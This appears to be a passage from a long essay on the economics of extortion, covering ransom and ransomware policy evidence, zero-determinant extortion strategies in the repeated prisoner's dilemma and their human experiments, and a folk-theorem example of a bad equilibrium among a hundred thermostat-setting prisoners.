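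Governments are also tempted to pay. UN Security Council resolutions forbid concessions to terrorists, but RUSI's *Closing the Gap* notes that important signatories do not support the ban in practice. *Four Myths About Ransoms* cites a 2014 *New York Times* investigation which found that European governments had helped al Qaeda and its affiliates earn at least $125 million from kidnapping while officially denying that they paid. In King's College London's *Uncoordinated international ban on terrorist kidnap for ransom demands* (2017), Anja Shortland argues that a partly applied ban leads kidnappers to expect more and therefore demand more. Her collaborator, Tom Keatinge, adds that kidnappers abuse the hostages whose governments refuse to negotiate. A country that refuses alone may therefore make its hostages more useful to kidnappers as a warning to other governments.

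### Do concessions lead to more kidnappings?

The strongest evidence for refusing comes from *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016), which estimates how much past concessions to kidnappers raised the number of later kidnappings. It uses a Poisson changepoint model, which treats kidnappings as rare events that occur at some average rate and estimates when that rate shifted. The increase was between 64 and 87 per cent for 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and between 26 and 57 per cent for the whole period from 1978 to 2013. An earlier study, *Hostage taking* (Brandt and Sandler, 2009), found that past concessions were the strongest influence on later kidnappings.

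The groups differ less than their names suggest. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a study for the research organisation RAND, reports how often hostage cases ended in concessions:

| Nationality of hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without the UK | 18.8% | 21.1% |
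| Ten "concessionaire" countries | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Even the concessionaires, which include France, Germany, Italy and Spain, conceded in fewer than a quarter of recorded cases. Before 2001, the United States had the highest concession rate, even though its policy since 1973 had been to refuse concessions. Other governments probably made some of those concessions on its behalf. The European Union and concessionaire groups share most of their members, so similar results for the two groups do not independently confirm each other.

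Brandt and colleagues estimate that concessions raised the median rate of kidnapping by 80 per cent for the European Union after 2006 and by 72 per cent for the concessionaires after 2008. The 87 per cent figure is the increase that the United States and Britain avoided by keeping to their policy. In the university's press release, Horner instead presents it as the difference between countries that negotiated and those that did not, which is a more striking claim.

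Jenkins looked for a deterrent effect in the number of Americans abducted and found none. The University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database lists 356 American victims between 1970 and 2016: 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s (data for 1993 are missing), 48 in the 2000s and 46 from 2010 to 2016. That is about eight a year. At that rate, chance alone would commonly move the annual total by three in either direction, so even a sizeable policy effect would be hard to detect. Americans also head the list of nationalities, followed by the British with 149 cases, the French with 143 and the Germans with 108.

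These totals don't show that refusal fails, because nobody knows how many citizens of each country were within reach of kidnappers. Americans travel and work in many dangerous places, and terrorists have other reasons to kidnap them. Sandler replies, in Horner, that Americans would be the leading target under any policy, and that concessions would have led to many more than the 84 American victims recorded since 2001.

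A larger count supports Jenkins's conclusion. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) lists 1,185 Westerners taken hostage since 2001 by terrorists, militants and pirates, including 225 Americans, and finds no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken. Its American total is more than twice Sandler's, mostly, it seems, because it covers more kinds of kidnapper and a few more years. This difference in coverage partly explains why the studies disagree.

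They also make different comparisons. Brandt and colleagues ask whether kidnappings of a group's citizens rise after concessions, while New America compares countries with one another. Both could be right if kidnappers seize whichever foreigner they can find. A French ransom would then encourage a gang to take more hostages of every nationality, including Americans. Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton of West Point, whose 2015 report Jenkins discusses, found little sign that jihadists choose victims by nationality, though they allow that ransoms may encourage groups to expand in general. On this reading, concessions do harm, but refusing them does little to protect a country's own citizens.

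The rise after concessions could also have another cause. A group that gets better at holding hostages will both win more concessions and take more hostages. In the later period, al Qaeda's affiliate was active in former French North Africa, where Jenkins notes that continental Europeans were easier to find than Americans. A changepoint model can detect the rise, but separating the effect of the ransoms from the group's growth requires data on who was available to kidnap and how capable the kidnappers were.

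Jenkins suggests that kidnappers may ignore American policy because they do not know of it, or do not believe it after the arms deals with Iran. They may also expect an employer to pay, since Washington has not stopped private ransoms. In Argentina, guerrillas facing a government that refused to bargain turned to companies, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions.

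In the cases Jenkins studied, what happened to the kidnappers mattered more than ransom policy. Brazil gave in repeatedly from 1969, releasing 15 prisoners for the American ambassador, 40 for the German one and 70 for the Swiss. Uruguay refused, but kidnapping had declined in both countries by the mid-1970s, after brutal campaigns against the groups responsible. In the United States, families routinely pay ransoms, yet kidnapping for ransom is uncommon because the police usually catch the kidnappers. This fits Selten's game, where a high enough chance of capture makes kidnapping unprofitable even if every family pays.

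Refusal has a clearer effect on people who are already hostages. New America found that jihadist groups freed 81 per cent of hostages from EU countries other than Britain, 33 per cent of British hostages and 25 per cent of Americans. If policy alone caused that difference, 75 of every 100 Americans taken would not come home under refusal. If concessions raised kidnappings by 87 per cent, 187 would be taken, but only about 36 would not come home. Kidnappings would have to almost quadruple before as many people failed to come home under concessions as under refusal.

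Policy is certainly not the only cause, as jihadists have particular reasons to kill Americans. Ransoms also fund attacks whose victims are not included in hostage counts. Still, a government that defends refusing to pay as a way to save lives needs to count the hostages it fails to recover, as well as estimate how many kidnappings the policy prevents.

### Italy freezes the families' assets

Italy tried to make refusal binding on families. A 1991 law required magistrates to freeze the property of a kidnapping victim and close relatives, and banned ransom insurance. In terms of Selten's game, the law was meant to reduce the family's offer to zero and to let kidnappers know this in advance.

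Such a law can work even if some families still pay. In the example above, the kidnapper gains 10 from a family that pays and loses 14.5 with one that cannot. If he can't tell them apart, kidnapping stops being profitable once about 41 per cent of families are unable to pay. But families have good reason to borrow from friends, pay in secret and avoid involving the police, and kidnappers can choose victims who have friends with money.

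Kidnappings became rare in Italy during the 1990s, but the decline cannot simply be credited to the law, because they had already fallen a long way from their late-1970s peak and the police had broken up many of the gangs. Jenkins concludes that the bans in Italy and Colombia had little apparent effect. The Italian authorities could also permit a payment to help an investigation. In 1997, kidnappers seized the businessman Giuseppe Soffiantini and cut pieces from his ears to press for money. He came home in early 1998 after the authorities allowed a ransom. The state was not willing to lose the hostage, which is the problem Lapan and Sandler described.

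### Ransomware: fewer payments, but not fewer attacks

Ransomware gangs lose less than kidnappers when a victim refuses to pay. They have no prisoner to guard, and withholding a decryption key or publishing stolen files takes almost no money or effort. They can therefore profit when far fewer victims pay.

Coveware, which sells incident response and negotiates with ransomware gangs, reported that 85 per cent of its clients paid in early 2019 and 23 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. The average payment in that quarter was about $377,000. If an attack costs a gang $10,000, an illustrative figure, the gang breaks even when just under 3 per cent of victims pay. Coveware's clients are not a random sample, since a victim with good backups may never call a negotiator, but its figures would have to be far too high for attacks to be unprofitable at that cost.

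Official American figures also show payments falling. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, using reports that banks and other financial firms must file, counted $1.1 billion in ransomware payments in 2023 and $734 million in 2024. The number of incidents barely changed, from 1,512 to 1,476, while complaints to the FBI rose from 2,825 to 3,156. Chainalysis, which sells software for tracing cryptocurrency, put worldwide payments at about $820 million in 2025, around 8 per cent less than the year before, while the number of victims that gangs claimed on their websites rose by about half. That victim count is the least reliable of these figures, because gangs sometimes invent victims and do not list everyone who pays quickly.

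So falling payments have not yet brought fewer attacks. Gangs may be attacking more victims to make up for those who refuse, which would make sense if each attempt is cheap. Payments have also fallen for reasons other than victims' resolve. Police disrupted two of the largest gangs, ALPHV and LockBit, between December 2023 and February 2024, and better backups make it easier to refuse.

Some American states have gone further and forbidden public bodies to pay. In 2021 North Carolina banned state agencies and local governments from paying attackers or even communicating with them. Florida's ban on payments by state agencies, counties and municipalities took effect in July 2022. Ohio's weaker 2025 rule lets a local government pay only if its legislative body formally approves the payment and explains why.

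Britain's plan is broader. In early 2025 the Home Office consulted on banning payments by all public bodies, including the health service, councils and schools, and by operators of critical national infrastructure. Nearly three quarters of respondents supported the ban, and in July 2025 the government said it would go ahead with developing it. Other organisations would have to tell the authorities before paying, and victims would have to report attacks.

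The American and British bans leave private firms as targets, so gangs may turn to them as the guerrillas in Argentina did. The bans are also hard to uphold when the hostage is valuable. In June 2024 a ransomware attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals, forced them to postpone thousands of appointments, and one hospital trust later found that a delayed test had contributed to a patient's death. Gangs will watch what a government that forbids payment does in the next such attack, and it has to keep to its rule.

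### What would show that a ban works

A fall in recorded payments would be weak evidence that a ban works, because the ban gives victims a reason to hide payments. The number of attempted attacks, including those in which nobody paid, is a better measure. Researchers would need to compare organizations under the ban with similar organizations outside it, for several years before and after it began. If attacks fell in the first group and rose by as much in the second, the ban would only have shifted attacks from one group to the other.

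The comparison would also have to cover the harm from each attack. A ban that cut attacks on hospitals by a fifth but doubled the time hospitals took to recover could leave patients worse off. A single state is also a small sample. If its public bodies suffer ten serious attacks a year, a drop to seven could easily be due to chance.

No published study appears to have made this comparison for North Carolina or Florida. Compulsory reporting, which Britain plans to introduce alongside its ban, would supply much of the missing data. It would be more useful if it started a few years before the ban, so that there was a record of earlier attacks.

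## Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

A kidnapper has to name his price. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can extort without making any demand, by cooperating just often enough that the other player does best to cooperate every time. In each round of this game, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. These are the standard payoffs:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
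|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| You defect | T = 5 | P = 1 |

In a single round, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1, although both would get 3 by cooperating. When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can make its cooperation depend on what the other has done. The best-known rule of this kind, tit-for-tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It leaves both players with equal payoffs, and theorists generally assumed that no simple rule could secure an unfair share. *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that some can.

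### How one player can fix the ratio

A memory-one strategy looks only at the last round. It consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each way that round could have gone. Some of these strategies hold the two players' average payoffs to a straight-line relation, whatever the other player does. An extortion strategy enforces the relation

own payoff − P = χ × (opponent's payoff − P),

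where χ, the Greek letter chi, is the extortion factor. With χ = 3, the extortioner gains three times as much over mutual defection as the opponent does. Press and Dyson give this example:

| Last round | Payoffs (extortioner, opponent) | Imbalance | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3, 3 | 2 − 3×2 = −4 | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0, 5 | −1 − 3×4 = −13 | 1/2 |
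| Only the opponent cooperated | 5, 0 | 4 − 3×(−1) = 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

The imbalance is the amount by which the extortioner's payoff exceeds 1, minus three times the amount by which the opponent's payoff exceeds 1. Each entry in the last column is the extortioner's previous move, counted as 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, plus one twenty-sixth of the imbalance. After mutual cooperation the imbalance is −4, so the entry is 1 − 4/26, or 11/13. Replacing 26 with any other number that is at least 13 enforces the same ratio and only changes how quickly the extortioner reacts.

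*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a short proof that the relation holds. From one round to the next, the extortioner's chance of cooperating changes by one twenty-sixth of the expected imbalance. That chance always lies between 0 and 1, so over 1,000 rounds the changes cannot add up to more than 1 in either direction. The total imbalance is therefore at most 26, or 0.026 per round, and the average shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer. An average imbalance of zero is the relation above. The proof holds however the opponent plays, and Press and Dyson show that a longer memory doesn't help the opponent.

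Press and Dyson call the family "zero-determinant" strategies because their proof sets a determinant to zero. Other strategies in the family let a player fix the opponent's average payoff at any value between 1 and 3, but no player can fix its own payoff in this way.

Against an opponent who always cooperates, the extortioner in the table cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. It averages 41/11, or about 3.73, and the opponent averages 21/11, or about 1.91. The opponent cannot do better, since it can raise its own payoff only by raising the extortioner's three times as much. A factor of 5 would give the extortioner 3.94 and the opponent 1.59. As the factor grows without limit, the extortioner's payoff approaches 13/3 and the opponent's falls toward 1, which it could get by always defecting. A larger factor therefore leaves the opponent less reason to cooperate, which limits how much the extortioner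 can demand.

Extortion can work even if the victim doesn't understand the strategy. In Press and Dyson's simulations, an opponent who kept making small changes that raised its own payoff always ended up giving the extortioner the maximum payoff. Chen and Zinger later proved this for a range of payoffs, and *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose, 2022) extended the proof to players who discount later rounds. The proof requires T + S > 2P, which the standard payoffs satisfy.

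Extortion also requires that the game be likely to continue. *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games* (Ichinose and Masuda, 2018) derives the minimum chance of another round that these strategies require. For an extortion factor of 3 with the standard payoffs, the minimum is 9/13, or about 69 per cent. Mistakes also weaken the extortioner's control. *Extortion under Uncertainty* (Hao, Rong and Zhou, 2014) shows that when players sometimes misread each other's moves, an extortioner can no longer guarantee that it finishes ahead, although it can still make its own payoff rise by a fixed multiple of any rise in the opponent's.

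### What extortion costs the extortioner

An extortioner never does worse than its opponent, but it can do much worse than it would have done by cooperating. Against tit-for-tat, it ends up with 1 per round when it could have had 3. Tit-for-tat forces the two players' payoffs to be equal, while the extortion strategy forces the extortioner's gain over 1 to be three times its opponent's. Both conditions can hold only if neither player gets more than 1, so the two end up defecting forever. Two extortioners also get 1 each, because neither ever cooperates after mutual defection.

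Partial resistance also lowers the extortioner's payoff. Suppose the opponent cooperates at random in a fixed share of rounds. If that share is two thirds, the extortioner averages 3, the same as from mutual cooperation, and the opponent averages 1.67. Below two thirds, extortion with a factor of 3 earns less than mutual cooperation. If the opponent cooperates half the time, the extortioner gets 2.56 and the opponent 1.52. Compared with always cooperating, the opponent gives up 0.39 per round and reduces the extortioner's payoff by 1.17. The extortioner always loses three times as much from resistance as the resister does, because the extortioner has tied the payoffs together in that ratio.

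Extortion also depends on commitment. Once a victim cooperates in every round, the extortioner could switch to permanent defection and collect 5 per round instead of 3.73. A victim who foresaw this would have no reason to cooperate, so the victim should give in only if the extortioner is bound to its rule. Press and Dyson imagine a player who sets the strategy going and leaves for lunch. Resisting this player is futile because it won't adjust its strategy. If the extortioner is still watching and might lower its extortion factor, the victim in effect faces an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both worse off.

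### Why extortioners do not take over

In a large population where nearly everyone extorts with a factor of 3, extortioners score 1 against each other. A rare player who always cooperates scores 1.91 against each of them, so cooperators spread even though they score less than the extortioners they meet. Adami and Hintze (2013), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, conclude that extortion with any finite factor is never evolutionarily stable.

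Unconditional cooperators cannot drive extortioners out. With the standard payoffs, an extortioner surrounded by cooperators gets 3.73, while the cooperators get 3 from each other. The population settles at four ninths extortioners and five ninths cooperators. Everyone then averages about 2.52, so even the extortioners do worse than the 3 they would get if everyone cooperated.

Other strategies can upset this balance. One is win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after a payoff of 1 or 0. Adami and Hintze tested it against a coercive zero-determinant strategy that holds every opponent to a payoff of 2. The coercive strategy outscores win-stay, lose-shift when they meet, with a payoff of about 2.45, but it gets only 2 against itself, while win-stay, lose-shift gets 3 against itself. If x is the share of the population playing win-stay, lose-shift,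 the coercive strategy averages 2 + 0.45x and win-stay, lose-shift averages 2 + x. The coercive strategy therefore dies out whatever its starting share, and simulations with 1,024 individuals gave the same result.

A coercer that recognised other coercers could avoid this weakness by cooperating with them and coercing everyone else. Adami and Hintze give an example in which such a strategy displaces unconditional defectors once it makes up more than a fifth of the population. They expect the advantage to be short-lived, because rivals can evolve to imitate whatever signal the coercers use to recognise each other.

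Extortioners can still help cooperation get started. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund mostly use the donation game, a simple prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator pays a cost to give the other player a larger benefit. Win-stay, lose-shift has trouble invading a population of unconditional defectors because it keeps trying to cooperate with them. An extortioner earns the same as the defectors, so extortioners can become common by chance. Once defectors are rare, win-stay, lose-shift displaces the extortioners if the population is larger than 1 + χ. Tit-for-tat can play the same part. Extortion does better in very small populations, where lowering a rival's payoff helps almost as much as raising one's own. With the payoffs that Hilbe and colleagues used, this advantage disappears in populations larger than about ten.

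Extortion is much more likely to succeed when the players come from separate populations, since extortioners then never meet each other. Hilbe and colleagues simulated hosts and the microbes that live inside them. When both evolved at the same speed, neither could extort the other. When the microbes evolved faster, they kept adapting to their hosts' behaviour, and the hosts came to extort them. In one case, the hosts ended up with more than 90 per cent of the gains from cooperation. The slower side wins here because it does not switch to permanent defection after succeeding, so evolving slowly works as a kind of commitment.

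### Generous strategies

The mathematics behind extortion also allows generous strategies, which fix the ratio between the players' losses relative to the mutual cooperation payoff of 3, instead of their gains over 1, and give the larger loss to the player using the strategy. Suppose the generous player's loss is three times the opponent's. If the opponent always cooperates, both get 3. If the opponent always defects, it gets 2.23 and the generous player gets 0.69. Even a selfish opponent does best to cooperate, because defecting lowers its own payoff too.

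Stewart and Plotkin found in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) that selection favours such generous strategies in all but the smallest populations. The examples with a ratio of 3 show why generosity can displace extortion. When the two strategies meet, both players' payoff relations hold only if the extortioner gets 2.5 and the generous player gets 1.5. Two extortioners get 1 each, and two generous players get 3 each. A generous player therefore earns 0.5 more than an extortioner would against either kind of partner.

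Stewart and Plotkin study the donation game, assuming that payoffs affect reproduction only slightly. They find that in a large population, a generous zero-determinant strategy can resist every possible rival only if it loses less than about twice as much as its opponent. They also simulated populations of 100 that started with extortionate strategies. When only zero-determinant strategies could compete, generous ones took over. When any memory-one strategy could arise, the populations spent over 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as chance would predict.

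Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund rank win-stay, lose-shift first among cooperative strategies, while Stewart and Plotkin found a cooperative strategy that selection favours over it. Both groups agree that extortion does not last in a single large population.

### Experiments with people

Real victims may not move steadily towards the highest payoff or reproduce in proportion to their payoffs. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each play 60 rounds against a computer program. According to *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalyses the data, the students were told only that they would interact with an opponent for many rounds. Payoffs in euros were a tenth of the standard values, so mutual cooperation paid €0.30. Some programs extorted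 with a factor of 3 or 1.5, and others were generous to the same degrees.

| | Extortionate programs | Generous programs |
|---|---|---|
| Program's average payoff per round, strong version | €0.192 | €0.237 |
| Program's average payoff per round, mild version | €0.208 | €0.235 |
| How often people cooperated | 34.2% | 67.7% |
| How often people cooperated in the last ten rounds | 39.7% | 76.0% |

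The extortionate programs outscored their human opponents, as they must in theory, but earned less than the generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing extortionate programs refused to cooperate at all, compared with one person in 30 facing generous ones. When someone cooperated 10 per cent less with the strong extortioner, the program lost €0.029 per round and the person lost €0.011, a ratio of about 2.6, which is roughly what the theory predicts.

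Hilbe and colleagues interpret this as costly punishment, and more than half of the participants said that a concern for equality affected their decisions. But habit could produce much of the same behaviour. People cooperated in 81.1 per cent of rounds after the program had cooperated and in 22 per cent after it had defected. Someone who just copies the other player's last move, without meaning to punish anyone, ends up in permanent mutual defection with an extortioner and in steady cooperation with a generous program. Sixty rounds may also be too few to learn that an opponent who keeps defecting still rewards cooperation on average.

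Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, tested some of these explanations with 256 students at Zhejiang University. Each student played against either the strong extortionate or the strong generous program from the German experiment. Half of the students played at least 500 rounds and half at least 60. Half knew they were playing a fixed computer program, and the others heard only that they had a fixed opponent. Each combination of program, game length and information had 32 players.

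Extortion beat generosity only when people both knew about the program and had 500 rounds. In those games, the extortionate programs averaged 2.94 per round and the generous ones 2.26. Half of the extortioners averaged more than 3, and all extortioners together averaged 3.13 in the last 60 rounds. Human cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56 per cent in the first 100 rounds to 76 per cent in the last 100. It averaged 68 per cent over the whole game, close to the two thirds at which a factor of 3 breaks even.

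Among people who did not know about the program, however, cooperation with the extortioner fell over the 500 rounds, and the generous program out-earned the extortionate one by more than it had in 60 rounds. Slow learning alone therefore cannot explain why people give in to extortion. Knowing about the program was not enough either, since in 60 rounds people who knew cooperated more with the generous program than with the extortionate one, and the two programs earned about the same.

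So punishment seems to fade when people have time to find out which strategy earns them the most and no reason to take the other side's defections as an insult from a person. Wang and colleagues also found that people who knew they were playing a program were more willing to cooperate just after it had defected, which a player has to do to discover that steady cooperation earns more. But we can't tell from the experiment whether these people felt no resentment towards a machine or simply realised that a fixed program would never respond to punishment. Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would treat a human who followed a fixed strategy in the same way. The answer matters because real extortioners are human, even though they can often make their commitments visible.

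Neither experiment allowed the extortioner to back down. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019), Becks and Milinski had people play 49 rounds against each other. In some pairs, there was no bonus. In others, one designated player could earn an extra €10 by finishing at least 10 per cent ahead, and in the rest, either player could.

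Without a bonus, people cooperated in 55 per cent of rounds and earned €0.231 per round. With either kind of bonus, they cooperated in 35 per cent and earned about €0.19, not counting the bonus. Becks and Milinski found that payoffs fit generous strategies in the pairs without a bonus and resembled extortion in the others, although they fit strict extortion only approximately when both players could win. Ten of the 18 designated players finished far enough ahead to earn the bonus.

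The extortioners' partners often responded by defecting, at some cost to themselves, but the extortioners did not become more cooperative. Those with a designated bonus even became less likely to return their partners' cooperation in the last 19 rounds. They earned more than the generous players, but would have earned less without the bonus, which was worth about €0.20 per round, more than the average earnings from the game itself.

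It is also hard for a victim to deny the extortioner a bonus for finishing ahead. With the standard payoffs and an extortion factor of 3, the extortioner is already 10 per cent ahead when the victim averages 1.05 per round, so the victim would have to refuse almost all cooperation to prevent a lead of that size.

Power over the partner has a similar effect, because a partner who can lose their place by resisting has more reason to give in. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* reports on groups in which one player could replace a partner, and classes 13 of the 29 players with this power as extortioners. The extortioners cooperated in 37 per cent of rounds and their partners in 59 per cent. The extortioners earned 27.1 cents and their partners only 16.1, while those who did not extort earned 22.1.

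D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, compared games in which extortion is part of a Nash equilibrium with games in which it is not. People tried to extort in both, but succeeded only when extortion was part of an equilibrium. In the other games, their attempts caused cooperation to break down. This fits the argument about commitment, because a victim has little reason to trust an extortioner to keep rewarding cooperation if the extortioner would gain by changing strategy.

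### Opponents who make fairness pay

A victim can do better than surrender or defect permanently by playing one of the "unbending" strategies that Xingru Chen and Feng Fu described in 2023. Against a player who sticks to one of these, an extortioner earns less the more it demands, so its best extortion factor is 1, which means an equal split. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (Chen, Geng and colleagues, 2024) examines an example called PSO Gambler, named after particle swarm optimisation, the machine-learning method that produced it. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) reports that strategies trained with this and similar methods against more than 170 opponents won standard tournaments.

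PSO Gambler always cooperates after mutual cooperation. If it cooperated and the other player defected, it cooperates again with probability 0.52. After mutual defection it cooperates with probability 0.12, and if it was the only one to defect, it defects again. From these probabilities one can calculate what an extortioner would earn:

| Extortion factor | Extortioner against an unconditional cooperator | The cooperator | Extortioner against PSO Gambler | PSO Gambler |
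|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1.5 | 3.31 | 2.54 | 2.14 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.25 | 1.99 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 1.91 | 1.30 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 | 1.86 | 1.17 |

An extortioner that demands more earns more from the unconditional cooperator but less from PSO Gambler, because PSO Gambler often responds to exploitation by defecting. The pair can then get stuck in mutual defection, since after a round of it the extortioner never cooperates and PSO Gambler cooperates only about one time in eight. Each round in which the extortioner exploits PSO Gambler is matched, on average, by almost four rounds of mutual defection. Compared with mutual cooperation, the extortioner gains 2 points from the exploitation and loses about 8 from the mutual defection. This is true for any extortion factor, so an extortioner that wants the highest payoff should not exploit PSO Gambler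 at all.

Resisting lowers the resister's own score until the extortioner changes. Against a factor of 3, PSO Gambler gets 1.30 per round, and it could get 1.91 by always cooperating. If the extortioner then becomes fair, PSO Gambler gets 3 per round, which is 1.09 more than a victim who gave in. Ignoring discounting, resistance therefore gives a higher total score if the extortioner becomes fair before about 64 per cent of the rounds have passed. An unbending strategy gives the extortioner a good reason to become fair, but against a fixed program that cannot respond, PSO Gambler gets 0.61 less per round than it would by always cooperating.

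In an evolving population, other strategies can replace extortioners even if no individual extortioner changes its strategy. Chen and colleagues simulated unconditional cooperators, extortioners and PSO Gamblers on a ten-by-ten grid. Each individual plays against its four neighbours, and when one dies, its neighbours compete to fill its place. With an extortion factor of 4, PSO Gambler was the most common strategy in the long run, and extortioners made up less than a third of the population. Raising the factor helped extortioners against unconditional cooperators but left PSO Gambler's share almost unchanged. Without PSO Gambler, extortioners with a large enough factor could make up about half of the population. The simulations include only these three strategies and assume that payoffs have a weak effect on survival, so they do not show how PSO Gambler would fare against a wider range of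 rivals.

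## A hundred thermostats: an equilibrium that is terrible for everyone

An extortioner gains when its victim gives in, but repeated games also have equilibria in which nobody gains. Each player keeps doing something that hurts everyone because it fears what the others will do if it stops. Jessica Taylor (as jessicata) posted an extreme example on the forum LessWrong in May 2023.

A hundred prisoners sit in cages, each with a dial that runs from 30 to 100 degrees Celsius. The temperature in every cage is the average of the hundred settings, and a prisoner's payoff in each ten-second round is minus that temperature. The heat never kills or injures anyone, so the game goes on forever. The prisoners would be warm but comfortable if they all chose 30, but they all choose 99.

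They do so because they all follow a rule that gives a required setting for each round. The required setting is 99 in the first round. After that, it is 100 if anyone set a dial below the required level in the previous round, and 99 otherwise. A prisoner who turns one dial down to 30 cools everyone by 0.69 degrees for one round but makes the next round 1 degree hotter, so nobody gains by doing this alone.

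The terrible equilibrium is possible only if the game has no known last round. In a single round, each prisoner's best choice is 30, because a lower setting lowers the average whatever the others do. If the prisoners know which round is the last, they will all choose 30 in that round, so nobody can use it to threaten punishment in the round before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, as in the chain-store game, so they choose 30 from the start.

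### What the folk theorem allows

The example is an application of the folk theorem, which got its name because game theorists all knew it in the 1950s but nobody had published it. The simplest version is about players with unlimited patience, who care only about their average payoff over the whole game. A list of average payoffs, one for each player, can arise in a Nash equilibrium if it meets two conditions:

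- It is feasible, meaning that some mixture of single-round outcomes produces it. In the thermostat game, any temperature from 30 to 100 is feasible.
- It gives every player more than its minmax payoff, the worst that the others can force on it.

If the other 99 players all choose 100, a player's best reply is 30, which makes the average (99 × 100 + 30)/100 = 99.3. This is the minmax level. No equilibrium can be hotter than this on average, because any player could do better by leaving its dial at 30 forever. Any average below 99.3 is possible in equilibrium, including 99.

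This version allows threats that nobody would carry out. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves a stronger version for subgame-perfect equilibria and players who discount the future but are patient enough. With more than two players, the theorem needs a condition called full dimensionality. As Wolitzky (2022) states it in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, the set of feasible payoffs above the minmax levels must have as many dimensions as there are players. Roughly, it must be possible to make one player worse off without making everyone else worse off, so that players who carry out a punishment can later do better than the player they punished.

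The thermostat game fails this condition completely, because all hundred players always get the same payoff and so the feasible payoffs lie on a line. For such cases, Wen (1994), in *The "Folk Theorem" for Repeated Games with Complete Information*, replaced the minmax payoff with an "effective" minmax. When players have identical interests, this is the lowest payoff that a set of actions can hold the group to if any one member, including a punisher, may switch to a better action.

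A small game from Yoon (2003), in *The effective minimax value of asynchronously repeated games*, shows why this can matter. Both players get the same payoff:

| | Second player chooses left | Second player chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| First player chooses up | 3 | 1 |
| First player chooses down | 2 | 0 |

The first player's ordinary minmax payoff is 1, because the second can choose right, and the first then does best with up. But choosing right also hurts the second player, who could get 3 by choosing left. If they start at down and right, the first player can raise the payoff to 1 by switching to up, and the second can raise it to 2 by switching to left. From any other starting point, one of them can raise the payoff to at least 2, so the effective minmax is 2.

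In the thermostat game, every player has the same amount of control. When all the dials are at 100, no single player can bring the average below 99.3, so the effective minmax is the same as the ordinary one. Wen's correction therefore does not rule out an equilibrium at 99.

### Would anyone really turn the dial to 100?

Many of Taylor's readers could accept that a prisoner would fear the punishment, but not that the other prisoners would carry it out, since they would suffer too. One commenter on a follow-up post, *Explaining "Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems"*, argues that the example cannot be subgame perfect because nobody has a reason to punish someone who has already chosen 30. The commenter adds that punishing those who fail to punish would not help, because no punishment can force a temperature above 99.3 on a player.

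Whether this is right depends on how long the punishment lasts. In the follow-up post's version, everyone plays 100 forever after any departure from 99. This is a Nash equilibrium if players are patient enough, since a player who departs gains 0.69 degrees once and then loses at least 0.3 in every later round. But it is not subgame perfect. Once permanent punishment has begun, the others will choose 100 whatever happens, so any player can lower the temperature by 0.7 degrees in each round by choosing 30, without further penalty.

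In Taylor's one-round version, there is a further penalty. With discounting, it is enough to check that no player can gain by breaking the rule once and then returning to it. There are only two situations to check:

- In a normal round, lowering the dial from 99 to 30 saves 0.69 degrees now and costs 1 degree in the next round. It does not pay if the discount factor is at least 0.69.
- In a punishment round, lowering the dial from 100 to 30 saves 0.70 degrees now. It also makes the next round another punishment round, at 100 instead of 99, which again costs 1 degree. It does not pay if the discount factor is at least 0.70.

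The rule is therefore subgame perfect whenever the discount factor is 0.7 or more. The commenter is right that no punishment can hold a player above 99.3 on average, but a player who joins in the punishment faces 100 only once, and 99 after that. At a discount factor of 0.7, the weighted average of that path is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 99, which is exactly 99.3. More patient players strictly prefer to join in.

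Impatient players can also get stuck, but at lower temperatures. If the punishment is one round at 100, the hottest stable setting is 100 − 0.7/δ, where the discount factor δ is the weight players give the next round relative to the present one. This setting is 98.6 when δ is 0.5 and 93 when δ is 0.1.

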